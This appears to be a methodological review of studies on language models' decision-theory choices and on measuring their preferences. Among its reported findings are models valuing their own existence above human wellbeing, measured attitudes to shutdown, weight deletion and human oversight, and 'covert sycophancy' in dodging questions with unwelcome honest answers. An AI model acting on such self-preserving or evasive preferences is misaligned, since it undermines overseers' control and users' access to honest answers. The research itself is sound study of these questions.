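| Reading of the two numbers | First player | Second player | Resulting payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended: each player gets their own number | B | Y | 3 each |
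| Literal: both players get the first number | B | X | 6 each |
| Swapped: each player gets the other's number | A | X | 4 each |

On the literal reading, there is no dilemma. Both players want the same outcome, B and X, so causal and acausal theories all recommend B. Only the swapped reading makes A better whatever the second player does. GPT-4's first reply used the swapped numbers but assigned one of them to the wrong option, so it did not identify A as always better.

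EDT could recommend A on the intended reading. Let q be the probability that the second player makes the matching choice, whichever option the first player picks. The average payoffs are:

A: 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q

B: 3q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 3q

A is better if q is above 5/6 (about 83%). GPT-4 never made this argument. In the second conversation, it wrote that it couldn't predict the second player's choice.

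### Four explanations for one choice

The conversations fit several explanations of why GPT-4 chose A, and further runs could have helped to separate them.

| Explanation | Evidence from the conversations | A run that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 misread the table | It used the wrong player's payoffs in its first reply | Write out all four outcomes in sentences |
| The typo confused it | It seemed always to defect after the correction | Alternate the two versions, with many runs of each |
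| It recalled a stock answer about Nash equilibria | It twice claimed that A and X, and B and Y, were equilibria | Rearrange the table so that the cooperative outcome is in another corner |
| It was disposed to cooperate with similar players | It chose A against another instance of itself | Replace the second player with a coin toss |

The last explanation fits GPT-4's behavior worst. A player who cooperates because the other player thinks the same way has less reason to cooperate with a human than with a copy, and no reason to cooperate with a coin. But GPT-4 treated the human just as it had treated its copy.

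The typo seems to matter, but the post doesn't report how many times the author ran the corrected prompt. The typo also can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt with the changed payoff contained it too, and GPT-4 still gave the second player the second number, as the author had intended. GPT-4 may have misread the table in only some runs.

Another reader suggested that GPT-4 wasn't following any coherent theory and was just making mistakes. The author replied that it was odd for the reasoning to be perfect only when the theories agreed. But there was only one run in which they agreed. If GPT-4 had a one-in-four chance of analysing each table correctly, it would fail on the three dilemmas and succeed on the changed game about one time in ten. The changed game was also easier, because B's payoff was 6 whatever the second player did.

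Defecting doesn't show that GPT-4 followed CDT either. Textbooks give defection as the standard answer to a one-off prisoner's dilemma, so a model could recall it. EDT also recommends defecting when the two choices aren't correlated strongly enough, which can happen even between two instances of the same model. Suppose a model knows that it cooperates in exactly 70% of runs. The program samples each run's words independently, so the model's choice in one run is no further evidence about its choice in the other.

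The author handled the experiment better than the conclusion. Before seeing any results, the author decided to publish the post to avoid publication bias, and made the same decision about the run with a human. The post also included the full prompts, which let a reader find the typo.

*GPT-4 is easily controlled/exploited with tricky decision theoretic dilemmas*, another forum post, took the opposite approach of looking for failures, and its author regenerated some answers until one appeared. On a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, GPT-4 gave the answer the author considered right twice before giving the wrong one. This shows that GPT-4 could fail, but not how often it did. When a reader asked whether GPT-4 had really fallen for the puzzles or only predicted likely text, the author agreed that it was probably best seen as a predictor.

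### Does every major model take one box?

*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blog post from June 2025, asked nine models whether they would one-box or two-box. They included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. All nine chose one box, although Mistral Small declined to answer until told to pick.

Models may have learned to favour one-boxing from LessWrong, whose users favour it far more than academic philosophers do. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong users, 63% favoured one-boxing and 7% two-boxing. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, the figures were 31% and 39%, and among specialists in decision theory they were 20% and 73%. GPT-4o and Qwen3 also both called the predictor "Omega", the name LessWrong users often give it, though the question hadn't used the name.

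Northeastern University reports that when the philosopher David Freeborn gave the 2020 survey to a range of models, most of them often agreed with each other, even on questions where philosophers tend to disagree. Their agreement on Newcomb's problem may therefore have little to do with decision theory.

The blog post's author doubted that the answers would stay the same if the questions were reworded, and noted that what a model says it would do might differ from what it does. Some preliminary tests also suggested that models cooperated with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma less often than they one-boxed. That would be incoherent, because someone who one-boxes for evidential reasons has the same reason to cooperate with a player who is similar enough.

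Early in 2026, another blogger repeated the exercise with seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3. All seven one-boxed again. The blogger then asked the models whether they would change their answer if the closed box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1 million. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes, and Gemini 3 became much less confident. Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer to this second question.

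The blogger suggested that models that switched hadn't been reasoning from principle. But EDT itself can require the switch. With the smaller prize, the averages become:

One box: r × $1,001

Two boxes: r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × $2,001

One-boxing now has the higher average payoff only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing averages about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010. DeepSeek and Grok both calculated roughly these figures, but DeepSeek took two boxes and Grok took one. The blogger considered Grok's choice more principled, but by Grok's own calculation, EDT recommends two-boxing. Claude kept one-boxing because it assumed that the predictor would be right, and EDT does recommend one-boxing if the predictor is perfect. The follow-up question didn't specify the predictor's accuracy, so we can't mark either answer wrong without knowing what the model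 assumed.

### Smoking and Sleeping Beauty

The blogger used another puzzle, the smoking lesion, to distinguish EDT from FDT. In this puzzle, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. CDT and FDT recommend smoking if you enjoy it, because abstaining can't remove the lesion. A simple version of EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking is evidence that you have the lesion.

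Every model that answered chose to smoke, though Kimi had little confidence in its answer. The blogger concluded that models seemed closest to FDT, which recommends both one-boxing and smoking. A more careful version of EDT can also recommend both. Someone who already feels the urge to smoke may learn nothing more about the lesion by smoking. The answers therefore don't distinguish FDT from this version of EDT.

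The models had also answered a question about Sleeping Beauty, who knows before she goes to sleep that she will wake once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. After tails, a drug erases her memory of the first awakening. Each time she wakes, she must judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads. All seven models answered one third, since only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. Others defend one half, because the coin is fair and she knew in advance that she would wake. The puzzle is about what to believe, so the models' agreement on it is little evidence of how they choose.

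The blogger warned that the word "personal" in the prompt might have influenced the answers, and that the models' confidence had changed with the wording. The blogger was logged in when testing two of the models, Claude and ChatGPT, so saved preferences could have affected their answers, though anonymous tests gave about the same results. The blogger called the work an exploration and said that a rigorous version would need thousands of runs per model. The models also answered the smoking question in the same conversations as the earlier questions, so their answers weren't independent.

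### Telling ability from opinion

A model might one-box because it favours EDT or because it has misunderstood CDT. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to ask the model both what each theory recommends and what it would do itself.

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues introduced a dataset, now called DTBench, that covers both what decision theories recommend and what a model would do. It has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Of these, 407 are ability questions, which have correct answers, and 130 are attitude questions, which don't. An ability question might ask what causal decision theory recommends in a situation, and an attitude question what the model would do in it. Random guessing would score 40% on the ability questions.

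The 2024 study found that models that scored better on the ability questions also sided with EDT more often on the attitude questions. The models it tested are now old, but newer ones show the same trend. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that more capable models were more favourable to EDT. In another recent analysis, the correlation between ability and siding against CDT was 0.8 across all the models tested. It was 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

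It is not known why more capable models favour EDT more. All models might lean equally towards it, with the more capable ones better at working out what it recommends. To test this, researchers compared ability and attitude questions about the same scenario. A model's overall ability still helped to predict its attitude after they accounted for how well it understood that scenario, which counts against this explanation. Other suggested causes are training on LessWrong posts and training on the outputs of other models.

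The ability questions can no longer distinguish the best models from one another. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. If a model this good at applying the theories one-boxes, it is probably not because it has misunderstood them.

Claude Opus 4.7's attitudes are harder to infer. Cooper, who checked the dataset's questions, examined 33 attitude questions on which the model didn't fully side with EDT. She judged 16 of them to be confounded, meaning that a model could give the "CDT" answer for reasons unrelated to CDT. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will make an AI agent behave more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" in all four runs, which counts as siding with CDT. But someone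 could favour EDT and still think no warning was necessary.

Another of the 33 questions had the same structure as the smoking lesion in a different setting. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, even though Cooper thinks that both FDT and the careful version of EDT recommend the opposite. In the blogger's test, Opus 4.5 had chosen to smoke. The two tests used different models and this is only one question, but the contrast could mean that models know the accepted answer to a famous puzzle but don't apply the reasoning behind it to other cases.

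DTBench also can't show which acausal theory a model favours, because EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of its questions. When researchers asked directly which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 runs. But in another user's test, Fable 5 took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, contrary to FDT, until the user told it to ignore what most philosophers think.

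### Varying how alike the players are

GPT-4's case needed an experiment that kept the payoffs fixed and varied how similar the players were. Kundu and colleagues ran one with nine models. They described a one-off prisoner's dilemma and gave each model a similarity score between itself and the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Each model chose ten times at each level.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it gave a similarity score, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, as CDT recommends. GPT-4o's choices were mixed throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of runs at 80% similarity but went back to always defecting at higher levels, which neither theory explains.

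A similarity score doesn't fully determine what EDT recommends. Many models treated it as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and most often assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With the payoffs in GPT-4's table, someone who reasons this way expects 3 from defecting and 1 + 3q from cooperating, where q is the similarity score, so they should cooperate when the score is above about 67%. A few replies assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite, which would raise the threshold to 83%. Two models could therefore both follow EDT and still make different choices at a score of 75%.

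These results are much better evidence than GPT-4's conversations, because most models changed their choices in the direction that evidential reasoning predicts. In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoffs and seldom the total for both players, so simple generosity is a less likely explanation.

Some results don't fit evidential reasoning, though. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and one of the Qwen models sometimes cooperated even when the prompt said only that the similarity score was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise, which an evidential reasoner would ignore if it knew they were random. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar. These models may have been responding partly to the suggestion of similarity.

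### Training a model to defect

Researchers can also try to change a model's choices and see whether its opinions change too. In one experiment, they trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 2 points and the other lost 1.

The training scored each answer by its average payoff against the other answers in the same group, and reinforced those with above-average scores. If 90% of the answers cooperate, a cooperating answer averages 0.8 points and a defecting one averages 1.8. Training therefore favoured defection, even though every player got nothing once all of them defected.

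After the training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct decision theory, over 1,000 runs. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way. This suggests that the model's choices in games and its opinions about decision theory are connected, though the researchers designed the training to make any effect easy to see.

Single answers to one DTBench question were misleading. The question mentions that LessWrong users overwhelmingly favour one-boxing, then asks the model whether it agrees more with EDT or CDT. Kimi answered "EDT" before training. After an early version of the training, it answered "CDT" and dismissed LessWrong users as "wannabe rationalists", which made it look as if training had reversed its view. The researchers then ran the question about 1,000 times each on the original model and the final trained model.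 The share of "CDT" answers rose from 11.8% to 25.4%, so the trained model still usually answered "EDT".

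## What it takes to show that a model has a preference

Researchers disagree about what experiments on models' preferences measure. Some believe that language models have preferences and that these become more coherent as the models become more capable. Others believe that much of what looks like a preference comes from the type of question researchers ask.

A stated preference is what a model says it prefers, and a revealed preference is what its choices indicate it prefers. A model might say that it likes sorting words as much as writing crossword clues, yet write the clues whenever it has the choice.

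### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the best-known case that models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers to reduce the effect of the order of the options.

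They then fitted a random-utility model, which assumes that the value of each outcome varies at random around an average. If outcome x has an average value of μ_x and a standard deviation of σ_x, the probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

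The fitted values predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also more decisive, and their choices rarely formed cycles, with fewer than 1% of triples being cyclic for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have developed value systems in a meaningful sense, including some that their developers wouldn't want. In some cases, a model valued its own existence above human wellbeing.

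These are stated preferences about imaginary outcomes. A model that chooses the parrot doesn't get one, so the choice has no consequences for it.

### Making models do the tasks they choose

Wang and colleagues made models perform the task they picked, so that the choice had a consequence. They ran three forced-choice experiments on 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

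In the experiment on tedium, models chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. The three tedious tasks were converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically. The three creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms. Each model made 900 choices, and in most of them the shorter version had between 5 and 80 items.

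A model might pick the shorter version just to write less, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks that required the same amount of output. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. This difference grew with capability, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among nine that don't, though the second figure could be due to chance.

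A model may choose shorter lists of tedious tasks to avoid mistakes rather than tedium. All three tedious tasks have right answers, while the creative ones don't, and a longer list of temperatures to convert gives the model more chances to get one wrong.

The experiment on questions used 180 questions from Quora and 20 "leisure" questions. To create the leisure questions, the researchers let models write about anything, then had Llama 3.3 70B write questions that could have prompted those texts. One was about what makes fungi so special. Nearly every model chose leisure questions over all other kinds. Requests to explain a concept or solve a problem came next, while requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low for all 20 models.

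Wang and colleagues measure the strength of these preferences in Elo points, a scale from chess. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically more than 600 points, so the model would choose the favourite about 97% of the time.

The leisure questions were also the only ones in this comparison that a model, Llama, had written. Llama was told to imitate the casual style of real users, but models may still have favoured something about the phrasing rather than the topic. The word "leisure" also overstates the finding, which is that models choose questions whose answers resemble what they write when nobody tells them what to write about.

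Wang and colleagues used a larger set of 514 questions to estimate the effects of 15 features, such as how obscene or how well written a question was. Models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 Elo points, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, since the model avoids having to say something unwelcome but doesn't flatter the user.

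This shows that the models avoid these questions, but not why. Their training may have made them careful about hurting people, although they tended to choose questions from people who sounded distressed. The models themselves also labelled the questions, and they agreed only moderately about which honest answers would be unwelcome. Most users ask one question at a time, so the model has no easier one to choose instead.

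The third experiment used 180 work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark based on real occupations. Models had to start the task they chose, but the researchers cut them off after 300 tokens without warning. Models favoured professional, scientific and technical work and avoided real estate. They agreed less about work than about questions. The median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.53 for work and 0.79 for the question categories.

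The researchers also gave the models free time. When the models could write about anything, 84% of their 400 essays were contemplative, and memory was the most common theme. When they had a computer and web access, different models chose different activities. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 often drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that the goals of training don't easily explain them. Developers have little reason to train a model to avoid tedious work, because much of what customers want done is tedious. But the researchers couldn't test the models before this later training, so they don't know when the preferences appeared.

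### Does coherence increase with capability?

On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the cycle rate. This result comes from choices that had consequences, and it supports the finding in *Utility Engineering*. However, the researchers counted cycles in the raw choices, including choices that depended on the position of the options. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, favoured the work task presented first over the one presented second by odds of 257 to 1.

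Without the models that had the strongest position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60 on questions and to −0.25 on work tasks, and the latter could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues reply that cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is true of the answers, but a model can also produce fewer cycles because it has become less sensitive to position, without its preferences between tasks becoming more coherent.

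Each of the three experiments used a single prompt template, so they don't test whether rewording the prompt changes the results. A smaller experiment on GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 used five wordings and two answer formats. The models chose among 12 tasks but didn't have to carry them out. The tasks included writing a poem, designing a water filter, creating a deadly virus, doing anything they liked and doing nothing.

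The experimenter set the rating for doing nothing to zero. Each task's rating then had the same sign for both models, whether they answered in free text or in a fixed format. But the size of the ratings differed substantially between formats, partly because both models often refused in free text to choose between two tasks with negative ratings.

The same experiment offered pairs of tasks to be done one after the other. A pair's rating generally rose with the sum of the two tasks' separate ratings, as you would expect if the model valued each task. But Haiku rated doing nothing below many single tasks and above pairs of those tasks. These ratings could be incoherent, or Haiku could favour doing one task but not two.

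### How a forced choice can turn indifference into a ranking

A program that fits a ranking to a set of choices will produce one even if the choices are random. Suppose a coin toss decides between every pair of ten tasks. Each task is in nine comparisons, and the luckiest will win about seven. The program will rank that task first, although the coin tosses reflect no preference.

Position bias can produce a convincing ranking. If a model always picks the first option and a researcher always lists the tasks alphabetically, the model will choose baking over cycling, cycling over drawing, and baking over drawing. These choices form a perfect ranking, but they have nothing to do with what the tasks involve.

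If the researcher puts the options in random order, the same model will look incoherent. The three pairwise comparisons among three options have eight possible combinations of results, and two of these are cycles, so about a quarter of the triples will form cycles. The number of cycles therefore depends on the design of the experiment as well as on the model.

Forcing a choice also hides how slight a preference is, especially at a low temperature.

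To avoid mistaking chance for a preference, researchers compare their result with a null distribution, which is the range of results their method would produce if the model had no preference. They find this range by simulating many sets of choices made without a preference and analysing them in the same way as the real data. They then check whether the real result falls outside the range.

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) compared eight models' choices between films with simulated choices. Each model made 20,000 comparisons among 200 films. Coin tosses would have produced cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in 25% of triples. In a second simulation, each film had a fixed strength that determined its chance of winning, and 16% to 20% of triples formed cycles. The models' choices formed cycles in only 4% to 13% of triples, so they were far from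 random.

The models favoured films that critics admired but few people had seen. They chose these films over box-office hits without critical acclaim in 66% to 88% of comparisons.

A model that isn't choosing at random may still be following a simple rule, such as always choosing the older film. That rule would produce no cycles between films from different years, and the acclaimed films did tend to be older. Jee and Shaw adjusted for release date, and the gap between acclaimed and commercial films barely changed. They acknowledge that their method can't tell whether models are drawn to acclaimed films or put off by commercial ones, because a forced choice shows only which of two options a model chooses.

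### Letting models decline to choose

According to *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether this ranking depended on forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model again favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", it chose that answer in every comparison.

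Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to the way researchers ask. They found similar effects on survey questions about values, where reversing the answer scale or asking for a number instead of the full answer often shifted models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

But a neutral answer can be misleading too. Developers train models to treat people equally, so "No preference" may be a learned response that hides a slight preference. Researchers could check by adding one life to one side. An indifferent model should then always save the larger group, whichever country its members live in. A model that still favoured the smaller group would have a preference that its neutral answers concealed.

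Neutral answers also affect how well stated preferences match revealed ones. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They measured stated preferences by asking models which of two values mattered more, and revealed preferences by having models choose what to do in 3,000 written dilemmas where values conflicted. They then ranked the values both ways and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

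| Question about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher; for Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. For the stated preferences, this removed pairs of values where a model had no clear preference, so the remaining answers predicted its choices better. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, some models gave so many that few answers were left for ranking the values. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so if a model is neutral about 90% of them, only 12 pairs remain to rank all 16. The low correlations in the last row are therefore weak evidence that models choose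 against their stated values.

The link with capability also depended on the method. More capable models tended to have better-matched rankings when models could give neutral answers only for stated preferences, with a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models. When models had to choose in both cases, the correlation was −0.2, which is compatible with no relationship.

The researchers also tried giving each model its own stated ranking before the dilemmas. This didn't reliably make its choices match the ranking better, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

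The dilemmas reveal preferences only in a loose sense, because the model doesn't face the consequences of its decision. Wang and colleagues make this objection to a 2025 experiment by Gu, Wang and Han, which also compared stated and revealed preferences. It asked models whether sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable, then told them that they controlled a trolley and had to decide. Both questions are about imaginary cases, so a mismatch could mean that the model applies its principle differently once it knows the details. It doesn't show that the model says one thing and does another.

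A model's preferences between tasks might also affect little besides which task it chooses. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences to motivate better work and found no reliable effect.

### The same outcomes through five instruments

Studies of models' preferences often differ in their models, outcomes and instruments at once, which makes it hard to tell why their results conflict. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, varied only the instrument. He asked the same eight models about the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown, losing memory between conversations, repetitive work and human oversight.

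Hung used five instruments, each five times on every model and outcome. In the first, the model had to choose between two outcomes, and in the second, it had to predict such a choice. In the third, it had to say how much of one outcome was worth a given amount of another. In the last two, the model could collect points but had to accept an increasingly severe outcome, with the severity described in either numbers or words.

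He then split the differences between the models' rankings into a part that stayed the same across instruments, V_same, and a part that changed with the instrument, V_changed. The share that depended on the instrument was:

V_changed/(V_changed + V_same) = 0.196/(0.196 + 0.028) ≈ 0.88

About 88% of the difference between models' rankings depended on the instrument. Hung compared this figure with results from 200 simulated studies in which the instrument had no effect. Noise alone can make results differ between instruments, so the share in these simulations averaged 28%, with a maximum of 44%.

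Similar instruments gave similar rankings. The correlation was 0.99 between the forced choice and the predicted choice, and 0.86 between the two points games. But the forced choice had a correlation of only 0.01 with one points game and −0.29 with the other. The negative correlation might be due to wording, because Hung had to write part of that game himself and can't rule out that its scale was reversed.

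Asking the same question more often can't solve this problem. With one instrument and unlimited runs, only about 12% of the variation in the measured differences between models would carry over to other instruments (0.028/(0.028 + 0.196)). Hung estimates that reaching a reliability of 0.8, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments.

The 88% figure covers only differences between models. If every model strongly preferred to avoid shutdown, that shared preference wouldn't count towards it. Hung's results also allow a similar calculation for the ranking that the models had in common. The instrument mattered less there, but about 62% of the variation still depended on it.

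Tests of a model's preferences can disagree even if the model has a single set of preferences, because the tests use different questions. For example, someone might rather lose their memory than be shut down, yet refuse to lose even a little memory in exchange for points.

The figure also comes from only five of the eight models. The method requires a score in every cell, so Hung had to leave out Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes, a model built on Llama. Claude refused 18% of the requests and gave an exchange rate of zero whenever it answered that kind of question. Removing any one of the five instruments left the estimate between 81% and 93%, so no single instrument was responsible for the result.

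Differences between models in their attitude to human oversight were consistent across instruments, with a reliability of 0.89. But the instruments couldn't distinguish the models at all in their attitudes to deleting a model's weights, losing memory or leaving a distressing conversation. Hung points out that the models may still have preferences about these outcomes. Their preferences may all be similar, or the instruments may be too noisy to show a difference.

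### Can a model choose inconsistently and still have a preference?

Inconsistent choices don't rule out a preference, because in random-utility models a chooser can prefer one option and still sometimes pick the other. But these models can fit any single choice rate, so testing them requires comparing rates across several pairs of options. Wang and colleagues and Jee and Shaw both used the Bradley–Terry model, a random-utility model in which each option has a fixed strength and the odds of choosing one option over another are the ratio of their strengths. If a language model chooses A over B by 3 to 1 and B over C by 3 to 1, it should choose A over C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If it chose A only 60% of the time, fixed strengths wouldn't explain its choices.

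Jee and Shaw ran a test of this kind by fitting the strengths to some of the film comparisons and using them to predict the others. The predictions were right 69% to 83% of the time. This was 82% to 90% of the best accuracy possible given how often the models contradicted themselves.

People change their answers too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session repeated six of the comparisons twice, and 404 people completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison was difficult.

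We don't usually conclude that such people have no moral preferences. Models' inconsistent answers in the film experiment followed a similar pattern, occurring mostly between films of nearly equal strength.

The comparison is limited because some participants may have reconsidered the question between sessions, while a model that answers the same prompt in a fresh context has had no chance to do so. Keswani and colleagues also changed which patient appeared on the left, so their figures include any effect of position on people's choices. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which chose mostly by position when the prompt set a short deadline, was far less consistent than the participants.

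### A worked test of one preference

Suppose someone claims that a model prefers writing crossword clues to sorting words alphabetically. A researcher could test this by asking the model to choose between the two tasks, using 20 versions of the question that each have different wording and different words to work on. The two tasks should require about the same amount of writing. Running each version ten times with each task listed first takes 400 runs, and in each run the model has to do the task it chooses.

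The other parts of the test check whether the result depends on the instrument and whether it fits the model's answers to related questions.

| What the model does | Versions × orders × runs | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses clues or sorting, then does the task | 20 × 2 × 10 | 400 |
| Chooses without having to do the task | 20 × 2 × 5 | 200 |
| Chooses, with "no preference" as a third answer | 20 × 2 × 5 | 200 |
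| Chooses clues or a sorting list a half, a quarter or an eighth as long | 3 lengths × 20 × 2 × 5 | 600 |
| Chooses between metaphors and clues, and between metaphors and sorting | 2 pairs × 20 × 2 × 5 | 400 |
| Chooses between two sorting lists of equal length | 20 × 2 × 5 | 200 |

The researcher should decide what counts as a pass before running any of the 2,000 prompts, as Jee and Shaw did for several of their checks. In the main test, clues win a version if the model chooses them in more than half of its 20 runs, and a pass requires clues to win at least 15 of the 20 versions. If a coin toss decided each version, clues would win that many only about 2% of the time.

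The test should count versions rather than runs, because some quirk of the wording might determine the model's answer to each version, which would then be the same on every run. In that case the 400 runs would contain only 20 independent results, and a null distribution based on 400 coin tosses would make chance look like a preference. The choice between two sorting lists shows how large the effect of such quirks is when the tasks are of the same kind.

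The shorter lists measure the strength of the preference. If the model chooses the clue task over sorting a list of equal length, but chooses each equally often when the list is a quarter as long, the preference offsets a cut of about three-quarters in the sorting work. Making the clue task longer would be a worse test, because some models in Wang and colleagues' experiment tended to choose longer creative tasks.

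The comparisons with metaphors test whether the model's choices are coherent. If it chooses clues over sorting by 3 to 1 and metaphors over clues by 2 to 1, it should choose metaphors over sorting by about 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

| Result | What the researcher can claim |
|---|---|
| The model gives the same answer to one version every time, but clues win only about half of the versions | It answers that prompt repeatably |
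| The task listed first usually wins | It has a position bias |
| Clues win at least 15 versions and lead in both orders, but the model answers "no preference" when it can | It leans towards clues when it has to choose |
| Clues win with or without the neutral answer, but only if the model doesn't have to do the task | It has a stated preference for clues |
| Clues win when the model has to do the task, in both orders and at least 15 versions | It has a revealed preference for clues over sorting lists of this length |
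| Clues win when the model has to do the task, shorter sorting lists win more often, and the metaphor results fit the predicted odds | It has a coherent preference among these three tasks, with a strength that can be measured |
| Clues win when the model only has to choose, but sorting wins when it has to do the task | Its stated and revealed preferences conflict, so any claim must name the instrument |

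Even the strongest result wouldn't show why the model prefers writing clues. It might avoid sorting because sorting is tedious or because it could make a mistake. To separate these explanations, the researcher could replace sorting with copying out a list of words, which is just as tedious but much harder to get wrong. If the model then had no preference between copying and writing clues, the risk of mistakes would be the better explanation.
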